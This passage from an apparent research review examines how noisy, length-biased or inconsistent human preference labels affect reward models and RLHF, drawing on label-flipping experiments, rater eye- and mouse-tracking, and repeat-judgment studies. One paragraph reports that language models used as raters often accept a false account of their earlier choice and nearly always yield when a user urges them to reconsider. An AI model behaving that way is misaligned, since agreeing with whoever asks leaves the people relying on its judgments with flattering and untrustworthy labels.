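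The appendix does not report the same experiment with random flips, so we cannot tell whether noise in general compounds with distractors or only errors on close pairs do. Poor performance is also an indirect measure of reliance on distractors, since a Feeding policy that ignores them can still fail by using the distance to the mouth wrongly.

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) use a more direct test in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*. In their picking task, a simulated robot has to pick up the larger of two cubes, which is always red during training. The researchers then swap the colors for the test. If the reward model gives higher scores to trajectories that pick up the smaller cube, it has learned color instead of size. The study is about adding written reasons to preference labels, not about rater error, but flipping some of the training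 labels and repeating the color swap would measure what Tien and colleagues had to infer.

### Errors tied to features of the movement

In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) compare random label flips with errors that depend on the trajectories. They use three walking and running tasks from DMControl and three Meta-World tasks in which a robot arm handles objects. A scripted rater labels pairs of trajectories by their true returns, and the researchers then make 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels wrong.

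The conditions differ mainly in which pairs get the wrong labels. One mislabels pairs of similar trajectories, on the theory that people confuse them. Another mislabels pairs with very different torques in DMControl, or different movements of the arm's tip in Meta-World, because jerky motion is hard to judge. A third mislabels pairs that the current reward model scores nearly equally. Hybrid versions combine two of these criteria.

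They tested these errors on *RIME*, a method Cheng, Xiong and colleagues designed for noisy preferences. It compares each label with the reward model's prediction, keeps labels that roughly match, and flips some that strongly conflict. PEBBLE, an older method, has no such filter. The table gives average returns (higher is better) over five runs in HalfCheetah, where a two-legged robot learns to run.

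| Pairs with wrong labels (40% of all pairs) | RIME | PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 309 | 234 |
| Similar trajectories | 270 | 231 |
| Very different torques | 114 | 135 |
| Nearly equal predicted scores | 2 | 188 |
| Similar trajectories with nearly equal predicted scores | 0.04 | 280 |

RIME did better under random flips and collapsed when the errors fell on pairs that the reward model itself could not separate. The loss function may explain the difference. A wrong label stands out only when the model predicts a clear margin. At a margin of zero, right and wrong labels have the same loss, so the filter cannot tell them apart. It may then keep the errors and discard correct labels elsewhere.

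PEBBLE's average was also higher than RIME's at 10%, 20% and 30% in the last two conditions of the table, so the collapse at 40% is the extreme end of a pattern, though one that is much weaker in other tasks. Li and colleagues write that methods without a filter can outperform RIME in a majority of settings, but their supporting figures, such as 94% for HalfCheetah, count the cases in which RIME was not the best of four methods. Under the seven kinds of feature-dependent noise they tested on both RIME and PEBBLE, RIME had the lower average of the two in 18 of 28 settings in HalfCheetah, 8 of 28 in Walker and 4 of 28 in Quadruped. Many of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

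Errors on similar trajectories often did less harm than random flips. In Walker at a 40% error rate, RIME's return was 360 with errors on similar trajectories and 120 with random ones. Li and colleagues reason that similar trajectories usually earn similar rewards, so a wrong label does little damage. They saw a similar pattern with real errors from a small vision-language model. Asked which of two images showed a pole closer to upright, the model gave the wrong label on 45.8% of pairs, mostly similar ones. The policy trained on its labels reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 with random flips at the same rate. But with a larger model that was wrong on 7% of pairs, random flips did less harm than the model's own errors, though this comparison rests on a single run.

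Differences between the tasks probably explain part of why 40% errors on similar pairs can be tolerable when under 3% on close pairs did so much damage in Feeding. Tien and colleagues also tried HalfCheetah with perfect labels, and with their two larger datasets the learned reward was roughly right. They attribute this to HalfCheetah's simple true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed. A reward model with direct access to the core feature has less need to rely on a distractor.

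Li and colleagues don't measure whether the reward model learned to favor or avoid high torque. Their noise also differs from the careless votes in population A, which nearly always went to the longer answer. In their data, torque helps determine which labels are wrong, but a wrong label favors the worse trajectory whether its torque is high or low. If torque and quality were independent, these errors would create no preference for torque.

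The main experiments in these two studies used only scripted raters. *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* compared scripted labels with crowdsourced human labels on three DMControl tasks and found that the scripted labels were a good substitute only in some circumstances. Policies trained on the two sets of labels could perform similarly even when the labels did not closely agree.

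## Flipping labels in Anthropic's dialogue data

People labeled Anthropic's dialogue data, so no formula gives the correct label for each pair. A researcher can still flip a known share of the labels and see how the reward model changes. A 2026 experiment did this and also measured how closely the model's scores followed length, which few noise studies do. The experiment is close to the test proposed earlier, except that it added random flips rather than the mistakes of careless raters.

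The training set had 160,800 pairs covering both helpfulness and harmlessness. The researcher swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a random 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of them, then trained reward models with the usual Bradley-Terry loss for a single pass over the data. The models were DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters), trained with five random seeds per condition, and Gemma-2-2B (about 2 billion parameters), trained with three. Every model then scored the same 8,552 test pairs, which kept the raters' original labels.

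The labels in the 0% condition already contain errors. The study estimates the existing error rate at 10% to 15%, citing the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its raters. That looks too low, since if the two groups made errors independently, each would have to mislabel about 24% of the data for agreement to fall to 63%. From a starting error rate of 24%, flipping 10% of the labels raises the rate to about 29%, and flipping 30% raises it to about 40%.

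The existing errors may not be random either. Bai and colleagues report that roughly 20 raters accounted for about 80% of the data, and that they assessed these raters mainly on how sophisticated their conversations were, not on how well their choices matched other people's. The habits of so few people could easily bias the labels in a consistent direction.

### Length correlation as flips increase

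The researcher computed 13 surface features for each of the 17,104 test answers, including character length, word count, list items and question marks, and correlated each feature with the reward score. The table shows the loss of accuracy on the test pairs and the Pearson correlation between length and score, which measures how closely their relationship fits a straight line.

| Labels flipped | Correlation of length with score | Drop in test accuracy |
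|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.16 | – |
| 10% | 0.22 | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 0.22 | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 0.29 | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 0.15 | 17.4 points |

For 50% flips, the researcher also reports a Spearman correlation of 0.39, which compares only the rank order of lengths and scores. Comparing it with the 0.16 without flips would exaggerate the rise, because that figure is a Pearson correlation. The Pearson correlation is about the same at 50% flips as without flips. The researcher attributes the low Pearson figure to scores being squeezed toward zero, but that can't be the whole explanation, because multiplying every score by 0.01 leaves a Pearson correlation unchanged. A curved relationship or a few extreme scores could produce the difference between the Pearson and Spearman correlations.

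The values of 0.16 at 0% flips and 0.29 at 30% are on the same scale, and this rise is the more useful result. Length accounts for 2.6% of the variance in score with no flips and 8.4% with 30% flips. With unlimited data, random flips would weaken every feature by about the same factor, so the rise fits the limited-data explanation better.

The correlation between length and score can rise even if each extra word earns fewer points, because scores shrink as labels get noisier. If the spread of the scores had halved by 30% flips, a correlation of 0.29 would correspond to slightly fewer points per word than the original 0.16. Length would matter more only relative to everything else that affects the score. That is enough to influence best-of-N selection, which depends only on the order of the scores. In reinforcement learning, the size of the scores matters too. Lamparth and colleagues note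 that multiplying the reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by it. A developer who lowers β to make up for weak scores would therefore restore the effect of length along with the other effects, and length would have a larger share of the total than before.

Correlating length and score across all answers can also mislead, because Bradley-Terry training fixes only the score differences between answers to the same prompt. If a reward model gave higher scores to every answer to a question that calls for a long reply, the correlation would rise, but training a chatbot on those scores would not make its answers longer. Lamparth and colleagues make the same point about their measure of linear reliance and give a version that removes such shifts. The equivalent for the flipping experiment would be to correlate the difference in length within each pair with the margin. It would also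 help to measure how much weight the scores give to correctness, since the experiment's 13 features are all superficial.

### Length order without any signal

When half the labels are flipped at random, they carry no information about quality, length or anything else. In 160,800 pairs, chance alone would leave an association with length of around 0.0025, about a hundredth of the length association in population A. Yet the scores of the models trained on these labels still had a rank correlation of 0.39 with length.

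That order must come from the network or its pretraining. One possible source is the new layer that produces the score, since its random starting weights could result in higher scores for either long or short answers. In that case, short answers should score higher with some seeds. If long answers score higher with every seed, the more likely source is the pretrained network, which may represent length so prominently that it affects the score even after almost no training.

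There is good evidence that reward models keep other leanings from pretraining. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Llama and Gemma language models using identical data and settings. They had each model score every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama models gave relatively high scores to words about achievement and freedom, and the Gemma models to words about love and relationships. The gap narrowed early in training and then stopped closing. Mitigating it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more, and a third base model, Qwen, still differed from the other two after 100,000.

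Their test used one-word answers, so it shows nothing about length. But it suggests that random flips could also matter by leaving more of a leaning from pretraining in place. By the formula for weak features in the worked example, 160,800 pairs with 30% of the labels flipped carry only about as much information as 26,000 pairs with the original labels, which may be too few if overriding the leaning takes 100,000. The reward model would then favor length partly because the labels were too noisy to correct this leaning, even if the raters had no such preference.

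### What accuracy misses

With 10% of labels flipped, the reward model's accuracy dropped by 0.9 points, but it ranked 11.3% of the test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels. This would happen if about 6.1% of pairs went from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. Some of these changes might also appear between two training runs on the same labels. With 30% of labels flipped, the model ranked 20.4% of pairs differently.

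The margins shrank much faster than accuracy did. In the study's fitted curves, the average margin halved at 16.3% flips for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. The study suggests that larger models may tolerate more noise, but two models are weak evidence, especially since they also differ in architecture and learning rate. With unlimited data, a margin should halve at 25% flips if the two responses are nearly tied, and at a lower rate if one is strongly preferred. DeBERTa's figure is about what one would expect. Gemma's is surprisingly high, perhaps because a single pass over the data had not produced large margins to begin with.

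Accuracy changes little because it depends only on which answer scores higher, and shrinking a margin from 2 to 0.5 doesn't change that. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in 2024 with four preference datasets and four language models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They reported that accuracy was largely unaffected until 30% to 40% of the labels were flipped. As flips increased, the predicted probabilities moved toward 0.5. They moved faster for Anthropic's data than for most of the others, which Shen and colleagues take as a sign that its labels were noisier from the start.

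Reporting accuracy as a share of the best accuracy makes the reward models look more robust to flipped labels than they are, because random guessing already gets 50%. With 30% of the labels flipped, models trained on Anthropic's data kept between 78.9% and 92.7% of their best accuracy. If the best accuracy was 70%, keeping 78.9% of it means 55%, which is about a quarter of the original advantage over guessing.

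Calibration even improved when Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in UltraFeedback, a dataset with machine-written answers and ratings. They grouped the model's predictions by probability and compared each group's average probability with how often its predictions were right. The average discrepancy fell from 0.183 to 0.086. The model had been overconfident on the test benchmark, and the noise made its probabilities less extreme. Better calibration doesn't imply better judgment, because a model that gives every pair a probability of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which answer is better.

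DPO shows a similar curve. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) used a large reward model as the standard of quality, corrupted its labels and trained a smaller language model on them, using Anthropic's helpfulness prompts and summaries of Reddit posts. Below 30% noise, another 10 points of noise lowered the win rate against the starting model by less than 10 points. Above 40%, it lowered the win rate by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model at 45% noise but made it worse at 50%. The large reward model had learned from human preference pairs, so it might score longer answers higher. If so, a drift toward longer answers would look like progress.

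Best-of-N selection shows the damage in the 2026 experiment more directly. Selecting answers with the reward model trained on the original labels raised the gold score, the experiment's stand-in for true quality, by 0.335. Selecting with the model trained with 50% of labels flipped was effectively no better than picking an answer at random. That model's own scores for the selected answers still rose with the number of candidates, but this is no evidence that selection was working, because the highest of 16 scores tends to exceed the highest of four even when the scores are unrelated to quality.

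The researcher could detect the corruption by comparing models in pairs. A standard statistical test distinguished a model trained with 10% of labels flipped from one trained on the original labels in 64% of comparisons, and in every comparison at 20%. A developer with only one set of labels has no cleaner model to compare against.

### Errors on clear and close pairs

One further condition flipped the labels of the 30% of pairs with the largest reward margins, and another flipped those of the 30% with the smallest. Both affect the same number of labels, but a rough calculation shows how different the two kinds of noise are.

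Suppose raters pick the better answer 95% of the time on the clearest 30% of pairs, 75% of the time on the middle 40%, and 55% of the time on the closest 30%. The association between quality and the labels, on the scale from the worked example, is

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.50.

Flipping the labels on the closest pairs reverses only the last term and leaves 0.44. Flipping 30% of labels at random leaves 0.20. Flipping the labels on the clearest pairs reverses the first term and gives −0.04, so the labels point slightly toward the worse answer.

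How flipping the clearest pairs affects a reward model's preference for length depends on what makes those pairs clear. If the pairs with the largest margins are mostly ones where a long answer beat a very short one, flipping them would teach the model to prefer short answers. If one answer in each pair is plainly wrong, flipping would remove most of the evidence for correctness and leave the length preference relatively unchanged. Readers can therefore learn little about length from such an experiment unless the researcher also reports how length differs between the clear and close pairs.

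Ordinary raters presumably make more mistakes on close pairs, which should make their errors less harmful than random flips at the same rate. In the robot-control tasks of Li and colleagues, errors on similar trajectories were often less harmful. Gao and colleagues, however, found no significant difference between random flips and errors concentrated on close pairs. That may be because the two kinds of noise are practically the same at high error rates. To reach 45% errors, their simulated rater had to choose almost at random on nearly every pair. The two kinds differ most at low error rates, where neither did much harm.

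### Secretly swapped choices

The 2026 study also tested whether raters notice when someone records the opposite of their choice. The method, called choice blindness, comes from psychology experiments in which people defend a choice they did not make. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs from the test set of Anthropic's data. For four of the 20, the next page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had selected, and they were asked to explain why it was better. In 182 of the 200 swaps (91%), raters wrote their explanation without mentioning that anything was wrong.

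The explanations themselves are more revealing than the headline figure.

| Explanation | Number of swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pointed out the swap | 18 | 9% |
| Described the answer the rater had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Described the answer on the page | 42 | 21% |
| Too vague to match either answer | 71 | 35.5% |

One rater praised an answer for giving more detail about what Columbus wanted to do, which described the answer the rater had picked but not the one on the page. Raters like this evidently remembered their choice and hadn't reread the page. Raters clearly adopted the swapped answer only in the 42 explanations in the third row. The coding was also strict, in that a rater who complained about the quality of the displayed answer without mentioning a swap counted as not having noticed it.

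The experiment shows that asking raters to explain a choice is a poor way to catch recording errors, and that a fluent explanation is weak evidence of a firm preference. The 91% figure is not a label error rate, and the experiment does not provide one, because the swap came after the rater had chosen and the original choice may have been sound. The experiment also does not measure consistency, because no one judged the same pair twice. Because the researcher picked the swaps at random, they cannot show whether raters' own mistakes favor longer answers.

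The study put 15 language models through a similar procedure, since developers increasingly use models in place of human raters. When a model's earlier reasoning was still in the conversation, it usually objected to a false account of its choice, although the most susceptible model accepted it about a third of the time. Removing that reasoning raised acceptance in some models from near zero to over 50%, which suggests that the models were mostly checking the claim against the text of the conversation. When the user described the choice correctly but urged the model to reconsider, nearly all gave in. Replacing human raters with models might therefore reduce one kind of inconsistency but add a strong tendency to agree with whoever is asking.

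### Noise on graded labels

Some datasets record which answer is better and by how much. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose a reward model for such labels. It learns thresholds that divide the margin between two answers into levels, from "significantly worse" (−3) to "significantly better" (+3). They trained it on HelpSteer2, which has human ratings on this scale, and corrupted between 25% and 100% of the labels in two ways.

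The first kind of noise, called systematic shift noise, moves a label one level up or down with equal probability. The second replaces the label with a random level. Average accuracy on RewardBench was 84.3% with the original labels and 84.6% with every label shifted. With random replacement, accuracy fell to 80.4% at 25% corruption, 75.7% at 50%, and 53.2% at 100%, which is close to chance.

Neither condition tests whether reward models are robust to systematic errors, such as a rater always rating the longer answer one level too high. The shifts go up as often as down, and a one-level shift can turn a slight preference into a tie but never into its opposite. The random replacements are also milder than they sound, because a label drawn at random is often on the correct side by chance. Replacing half the labels therefore weakens the signal about as much as flipping a quarter of them.

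### Detecting a shift toward length with accuracy tests

Accuracy on held-out preference pairs is a poor way to detect whether a reward model relies on length, because those pairs usually share the training pairs' bias toward longer answers. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites figures that raters chose the longer answer in 56% to 63% of pairs across open preference datasets. A model that always picked the longer answer would score that well on them. If label noise makes a reward model worse at judging quality and more reliant on length, the reliance on length therefore restores part of the lost accuracy.

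A benchmark can do better by varying style separately from correctness. *RM-Bench* (2024) gives right and wrong answers in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. The right answer has the more elaborate style in Easy comparisons, the styles match in Normal ones, and the wrong answer has the more elaborate style in Hard ones. *RM-Bench* tested nearly 40 reward models, and even the best struggled to beat chance in the Hard comparisons.

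The average of the three can still hide a large change. Wang, Donoway and Murfet reweighted a reward model's training pairs to reduce its reliance on style. Accuracy on Hard rose by 14.2 points and accuracy on Easy fell by 14.0, but the overall score changed by only 0.4. The average could also hide the reverse, where a reward model comes to rely more on length and gains about as much on Easy as it loses on Hard.

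Afsharrad and colleagues report separate Easy and Hard scores for their noisy labels, and the gap between the two roughly indicates how much the reward model relies on style.

| Corrupted labels | Easy | Hard | Gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 41.8% | 44.4 points | 65.4% |
| All shifted one level | 88.6% | 37.1% | 51.5 points | 64.7% |
| 25% random | 85.7% | 43.0% | 42.7 points | 65.5% |
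| 50% random | 88.6% | 34.6% | 54.0 points | 62.9% |
| 75% random | 76.8% | 40.5% | 36.3 points | 59.7% |
| 100% random | 54.2% | 37.1% | 17.1 points | 45.2% |

At 50% random labels, the gap widened by almost 10 points while the average fell by 2.5, as one would expect if noise pushed the model toward style. But the gap narrowed slightly at 25% and considerably at 75%, and without error bars it is hard to tell a real effect from variation between training runs. With entirely random labels, the model still did 17 points better when the right answer was more elaborate. This resembles the length ordering that remained in the flipping experiment, although the model also scored below chance overall.

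Even detailed scores on a fixed test may not show what happens when a chatbot is trained on the reward. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models after randomly flipping a different share of the training labels for each. They treated each model in turn as the true reward and used the other nine to select answers or train the chatbot. Higher accuracy generally went with better results, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for reinforcement learning, but reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different results. Because the models treated as the true reward were also trained on noisy labels, the experiment could not have detected a preference for longer answers that all ten shared.

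Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can establish that an attempt to remove a bias succeeded, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer, because optimization produces answers that were not in the test. They recommend applying best-of-N selection or reinforcement learning to at least two starting models and reporting how length, expressed confidence and sycophancy change, along with correctness. The flipping experiment could do this by recording the length and correctness of the selected answers at each flip rate. If flipping 30% of the labels made the selected answers longer but not more often correct, that would be much stronger evidence than a correlation of 0.29.

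## How human raters read, skim and contradict themselves

Unlike random flips, real raters' mistakes have causes, some of which may lie in the text. To see what raters read before they choose, de Langis and colleagues tracked the mouse movements of 300 raters, recruited online, as they judged the 1,000 Anthropic pairs mentioned earlier. The resulting dataset, PreferRead, contains three judgments of each pair. Each rater earned $3 for completing a tutorial and judging 10 pairs. The screen blurred all text except what was under the mouse, so the software could record which words a rater uncovered, in what order and for how long.

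### Where raters stop reading

Raters seldom skipped the beginning of an answer, but they skipped more words as it went on. On average they skipped 21.7 words of the answer they rejected and 15.6 words of the one they chose. De Langis and colleagues suspect that raters often recognize the weaker answer early and stop reading it. The recordings are also consistent with raters rejecting an answer because they never reached its best part.

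In both cases the end of an answer affects the label less than the beginning does, and raters can easily miss a wrong figure in the last paragraph. But even a rater who uncovers very little can tell which answer is longer, because blurred text presumably still takes up space on the screen.

Agreement among these raters was low (alpha of 0.25, as reported earlier). Raters who agreed were more likely to reread part of the text, while those who disagreed were more likely to go back and forth between the two answers. The table compares three other measures.

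| Reading behavior | Raters who agreed | Raters who disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Time per word | 315 ms | 338 ms |
| Moves between prompt and answers | 2.42 | 2.56 |
| Share of words read | 58% | 57% |

The differences in the first two rows are small but statistically significant. Raters who disagreed read more slowly, the opposite of what we would expect if haste caused most disagreement. The most likely explanation is that some pairs are hard to judge. When two answers are similar in quality, conscientious raters hesitate and are more likely to disagree. A developer who discards the labels of hesitant raters might therefore lose careful work on difficult pairs.

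The last row matters most for spurious features. Raters who agreed had read roughly as much of the text as raters who disagreed. De Langis and colleagues conclude that skimming need not harm label quality, but the comparison only shows that it need not lower agreement. Skimmers who use the same cue will also agree with one another.

Raters who agree may read just as much as raters who disagree, even when skimming affects their choices. Suppose half of the raters read 75% of the words and pick the better answer 80% of the time, whatever its length. The other half read 40% of the words and pick the longer answer 80% of the time, whatever its quality. As before, quality and length are independent. Two careful raters agree on 68% of pairs (0.8² + 0.2²), and so do two skimmers. A careful rater and a skimmer agree on 50%, which brings overall agreement to 59%. Because two skimmers agree as often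 as two careful raters, the average share of words read is 57.5% both among raters who agree and among those who disagree. PreferRead's result is therefore consistent with skimming having no effect on choices, but also with every skimmer going by length.

In survey research, satisficing means giving an acceptable answer with as little effort as possible. A rater who satisfices might always click the answer on the left, so a bias toward one side is a common warning sign. PreferRead's raters had no such bias, but this rules out only the simplest shortcut. The software placed the answers at random, so a rater who always clicked the longer one would still have clicked left and right about equally often.

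### Scores that change on repeat

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for raters who contradict themselves in PRISM, where people score chatbot answers, and PluriHarms, where 100 people score how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. Both datasets use a scale of about 100 points. They matched items with similar prompts and counted a rater as inconsistent if the rater's two scores differed by at least 15 points.

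| Dataset | Inconsistent matches | Pooled rate | Median rate per rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 136 of 683 | 19.9% | 56.4% |
| PluriHarms | 240 of 673 | 35.7% | 36.7% |

Unlike the two rates for PluriHarms, the two for PRISM do not agree. A few very consistent raters could explain the gap if they contributed most of the matches. A simpler explanation is that the median comes from a different pool. In a robustness check at the same similarity threshold, the researchers report 24,138 inconsistent matches out of 43,933 (54.9%), close to the median of 56.4%.

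That larger pool is weak evidence of self-contradiction. Matching by prompt can pair different answers to the same question, and a rater may have good reason to score them differently. Even among the 136 inconsistent matches in the table, only 65 involved identical answers. This makes it hard to interpret the paper's statement that the typical PRISM rater gave conflicting scores more than half the time.

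The clearest cases are the 44 in which a rater scored an identical prompt and answer from the same model at least 15 points apart. The average gap was 35 points. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these as non-attitudes. In one, a rater scored a correct explanation of the rules for burying a geocache at 89 and, on another occasion, at 15. The researchers classified another 14 as preferences the rater constructed on the spot. In one, a user asked for a story about chicken and dumplings and received advice on writing a cookbook, which the rater scored at 100 and 50. Four cases looked like confusion or inattention, and one like a real but unsettled opinion.

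The researchers inferred these categories from the content and did not ask the raters what they had been thinking. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes because they could not imagine a stable preference about them. They recognized inattention mainly when a rater gave a decent score to an obviously broken answer, so they would have counted a careless click on a greeting as a non-attitude. The four cases attributed to inattention are therefore a poor guide to how often carelessness causes inconsistency. The 44 cases also cannot be used to estimate an overall error rate, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent.

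### Errors that follow the wording

PluriHarms offers more evidence on whether such errors are random, because three of its matched pairs of prompts ask for essentially the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of cases, a rater's two scores on such a pair differed by more than 30 points.

One pair is about reverse-engineering an app for security research. About 22% of raters changed their score by more than 30 points between the two versions, but the average scores were almost identical (48.2 and 49.3) because some raters moved up and others down. Averaging over enough people would remove most of this inconsistency, as it would with random errors.

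The other revealing pair of questions is about pushing a nuclear reactor past its safety limits. About 24% of raters, a similar share to the first pair, changed their score by more than 30 points between the two versions, and one went from 100 to 0. In the first pair the errors mostly cancelled out, but here the average changed with the wording, from 79.6 for the version that mentions "ignoring alarms" to 64.7 for the one about suppressing automatic shutdown.

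One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and a reader could reasonably find one reactor request slightly more alarming than the other. The scores also measure the harmfulness of a prompt rather than a choice between two answers. Still, the contrast shows why a rate of inconsistency should be reported with its direction. For preference data, this would mean reporting how often raters change their choice when they see the same comparison again and how often the change favors the longer answer.

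### Inconsistent raters and milder harm ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that inconsistent raters judge prompts less harmful. Raters above the median for inconsistency gave harm scores 13 points lower on average than raters below it, and inconsistency correlated with average harm score at −0.65. This would mean that their errors bias harm scores downward rather than averaging out.

These figures are based on a different measure from the one in the table. The researchers grouped each rater's prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and computed how much the rater's scores varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation expected in random groups of the same rater's scores. A high ratio counts as inconsistency, even though the rater never sees the same prompt twice.

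A perfectly consistent rater can have a high ratio. For example, five prompts on one theme might have true harm levels of 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100. A strict rater gives 100 to everything above 50, so all five get the same score. A lenient rater gives 100 to everything above 75 and zero to the rest, so the scores are 0, 0, 100, 100 and 100. The lenient rater looks much less consistent, though both would repeat every score exactly. Some of the correlation may therefore reflect where raters set their thresholds.

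The researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took a majority vote on whether the prompt was harmful, with 50 as the cutoff. They report that removing the more inconsistent raters flipped the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. In the appendix, they count 17 prompts that flipped when only the more consistent raters voted and 11 that flipped when only the less consistent ones did, but they don't show how these counts lead to 18.6%. Whatever the exact share, a filter that removes lenient raters changes the standard of harm as well as the amount of noise. If careless raters also favored long answers, the same kind of filter could reduce length bias, but it could also remove people who sincerely want more detail.

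Ghafouri and colleagues did not train reward models on filtered and unfiltered data. They call it an open question whether filtering or weighting the data by consistency would improve a reward model.

### Inattention or no preference

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone does not explain why raters contradict themselves. If it did, clearer tasks and better screening would remove most of the inconsistency, and there would be no need for a theory of missing preferences. But they find that inconsistency persists among raters who pass attention checks and are consistent on unambiguous items. It also varies with wording and type of content, which pure disengagement would not explain. In their statistical models, demographic, psychological and behavioral traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so there is no easily identifiable group of bad raters to exclude.

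The reply is effective against the idea that raters click at random, but less effective against the idea that they pay partial attention. A rater who skims is likely to react to a vivid phrase such as "ignoring alarms", so sensitivity to wording is as consistent with inattention as with a preference made up on the spot. The same person can also read closely in the morning and skim in the afternoon, in which case stable traits would predict little.

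Passing an attention check also doesn't rule out errors that follow a cue. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* included a test in which one of two answers belonged to a different prompt. Raters scored the misplaced answer lower more than 97% of the time, but they also marked it as having more factual errors and internal contradictions, although neither depends on the prompt. The researchers suspect that raters formed an overall impression first and that it influenced their more specific judgments.

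A rater with no preference needs a way to record a tie, while a rater who skims needs more time or a reason to read to the end. De Langis and colleagues suggest comprehension questions about the later part of each answer. Statistical models that estimate each rater's reliability can reduce the weight of erratic votes, but they can miss a rater who always picks the longer answer, because that rater is consistent.

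### Choices repeated after three days

Most of this evidence comes from scores. The most direct evidence on choices between two answers is the small repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Only one answer in each pair used personal information about the participant. Those who repeated their judgments three days later could not see their earlier choices.

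| First judgment | Same answer preferred on repeat | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

These participants were in a good position to know what they wanted, and the researchers had picked pairs whose answers differed substantially. Even so, about a quarter of the strong preferences no longer held three days later. Not all of these changes were reversals, because participants could also say that the two answers were about the same.

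The Bradley-Terry model would predict this pattern. But the gap between 73.9% and 58.6% is only about 1.4 standard errors, and 75 judgments from ten people carry less information than 75 independent ones. The researchers still used only the strong preferences to test their reward model, which is a reasonable way to get more stable labels. But this would not remove a length bias if people feel strongly about length, and the reported results of the repeat test do not show whether changed choices moved toward the longer answer.

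### Stress and fatigue

A rater's judgment might also change with working conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that raters under sustained stress may come to prefer different answers. If many raters work for the same company on the same distressing material, their preferences could shift together.

The arithmetic is simple. Let p₀ be the usual probability of preferring one answer, f the share of votes that stressed raters cast, and δ the change that stress makes to their probability. The overall probability is then

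p = p₀ + fδ.

With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, an answer that would have won half the votes wins 53%. Its margin rises from zero to about 0.12.

The shift would be the same size if the raters became stressed independently of one another, but correlation between raters makes the data less informative than the number of raters suggests. In the paper's example, raters work in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, so 1,000 raters provide only about as much information as 48 independent ones.

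These figures illustrate the argument, and nobody has tested the proposal on real raters. The planned pilot would look for signs of the effect in the answers of three versions of one language model. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that the pilot could not link the effect to the raters' state, and that testing their central prediction would require private data on individual raters. They also predict a lean toward emotional validation, such as immediate and unconditional sympathy, and make no prediction about length.

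The same method would suit a study of fatigue. A company that keeps timestamps could check whether raters choose the longer answer more often late in a session than early in it. It would need to assign pairs to time slots at random, because otherwise a change in the mix of prompts could be mistaken for a change in the raters.

### Length and quality in expert judgments

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked 51 practicing lawyers to judge a language model's work on 30 realistic legal tasks. The researchers had instructed the model to write at three levels of quality, labeled excellent, good and intermediate. The lawyers preferred the output from the higher level in 66.9% of comparisons.

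The higher-quality outputs also tended to be longer. To separate the effects of quality and length, the researchers rewrote the lower-quality output in some pairs to make it the longer one, and had returning lawyers judge 300 of these comparisons. They assumed that being longer helps the higher-quality output as much as being shorter hurts it, and that the effects of all other differences stay the same. Under these assumptions, about 66% of the higher-quality output's original advantage over an even split is attributable to length.

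As a rough illustration, if that share applied to the 16.9-point advantage in the full set of comparisons, about 11 points would be associated with length and 6 with everything else. When the better output was the shorter one, the 11 points would count against it and the 6 would still count for it, so it would win only about 45% of the time.

Yang and colleagues warn against treating the whole 66% as bias. Good legal work often needs space to cover exceptions and competing interpretations, so the researchers may have added useful analysis when they generated a longer version of a weaker output. The experiment shows that the lawyers' choices depended heavily on something that changes with length, but it doesn't show how much of that was padding.

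The lawyers took a median of 1.9 minutes to compare two outputs and 4.7 minutes to score one against a detailed list of criteria, yet the comparisons matched the intended order of quality much better than the scores did. Yang and colleagues suggest that some of the time saved may come from shortcuts such as favoring the longer output, but they did not test this. The advantage of comparisons was similar across annotation times. That doesn't show whether judges used shortcuts, because fast judges could have gotten the order right by favoring length while slower ones considered substance.

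Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, analyzed 26,804 comparisons of medical answers by more than 736 clinicians and found that the preferred answers were systematically longer. For 5,168 of the comparisons, the same clinician also rated both answers on criteria such as accuracy and harmlessness. In 19.8% of these, the preferred answer scored no higher on any of the safety criteria.

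Clinicians rarely contradicted their own ratings outright. They chose the answer they had rated as less accurate in 2.1% of cases and the one they had rated as less harmless in 4.0%. Much more often, they had rated the two answers equally, as one would expect on a five-point scale, and chose between them on some other basis. If they chose the clearer explanation, the preference was sensible, but it isn't evidence about safety.

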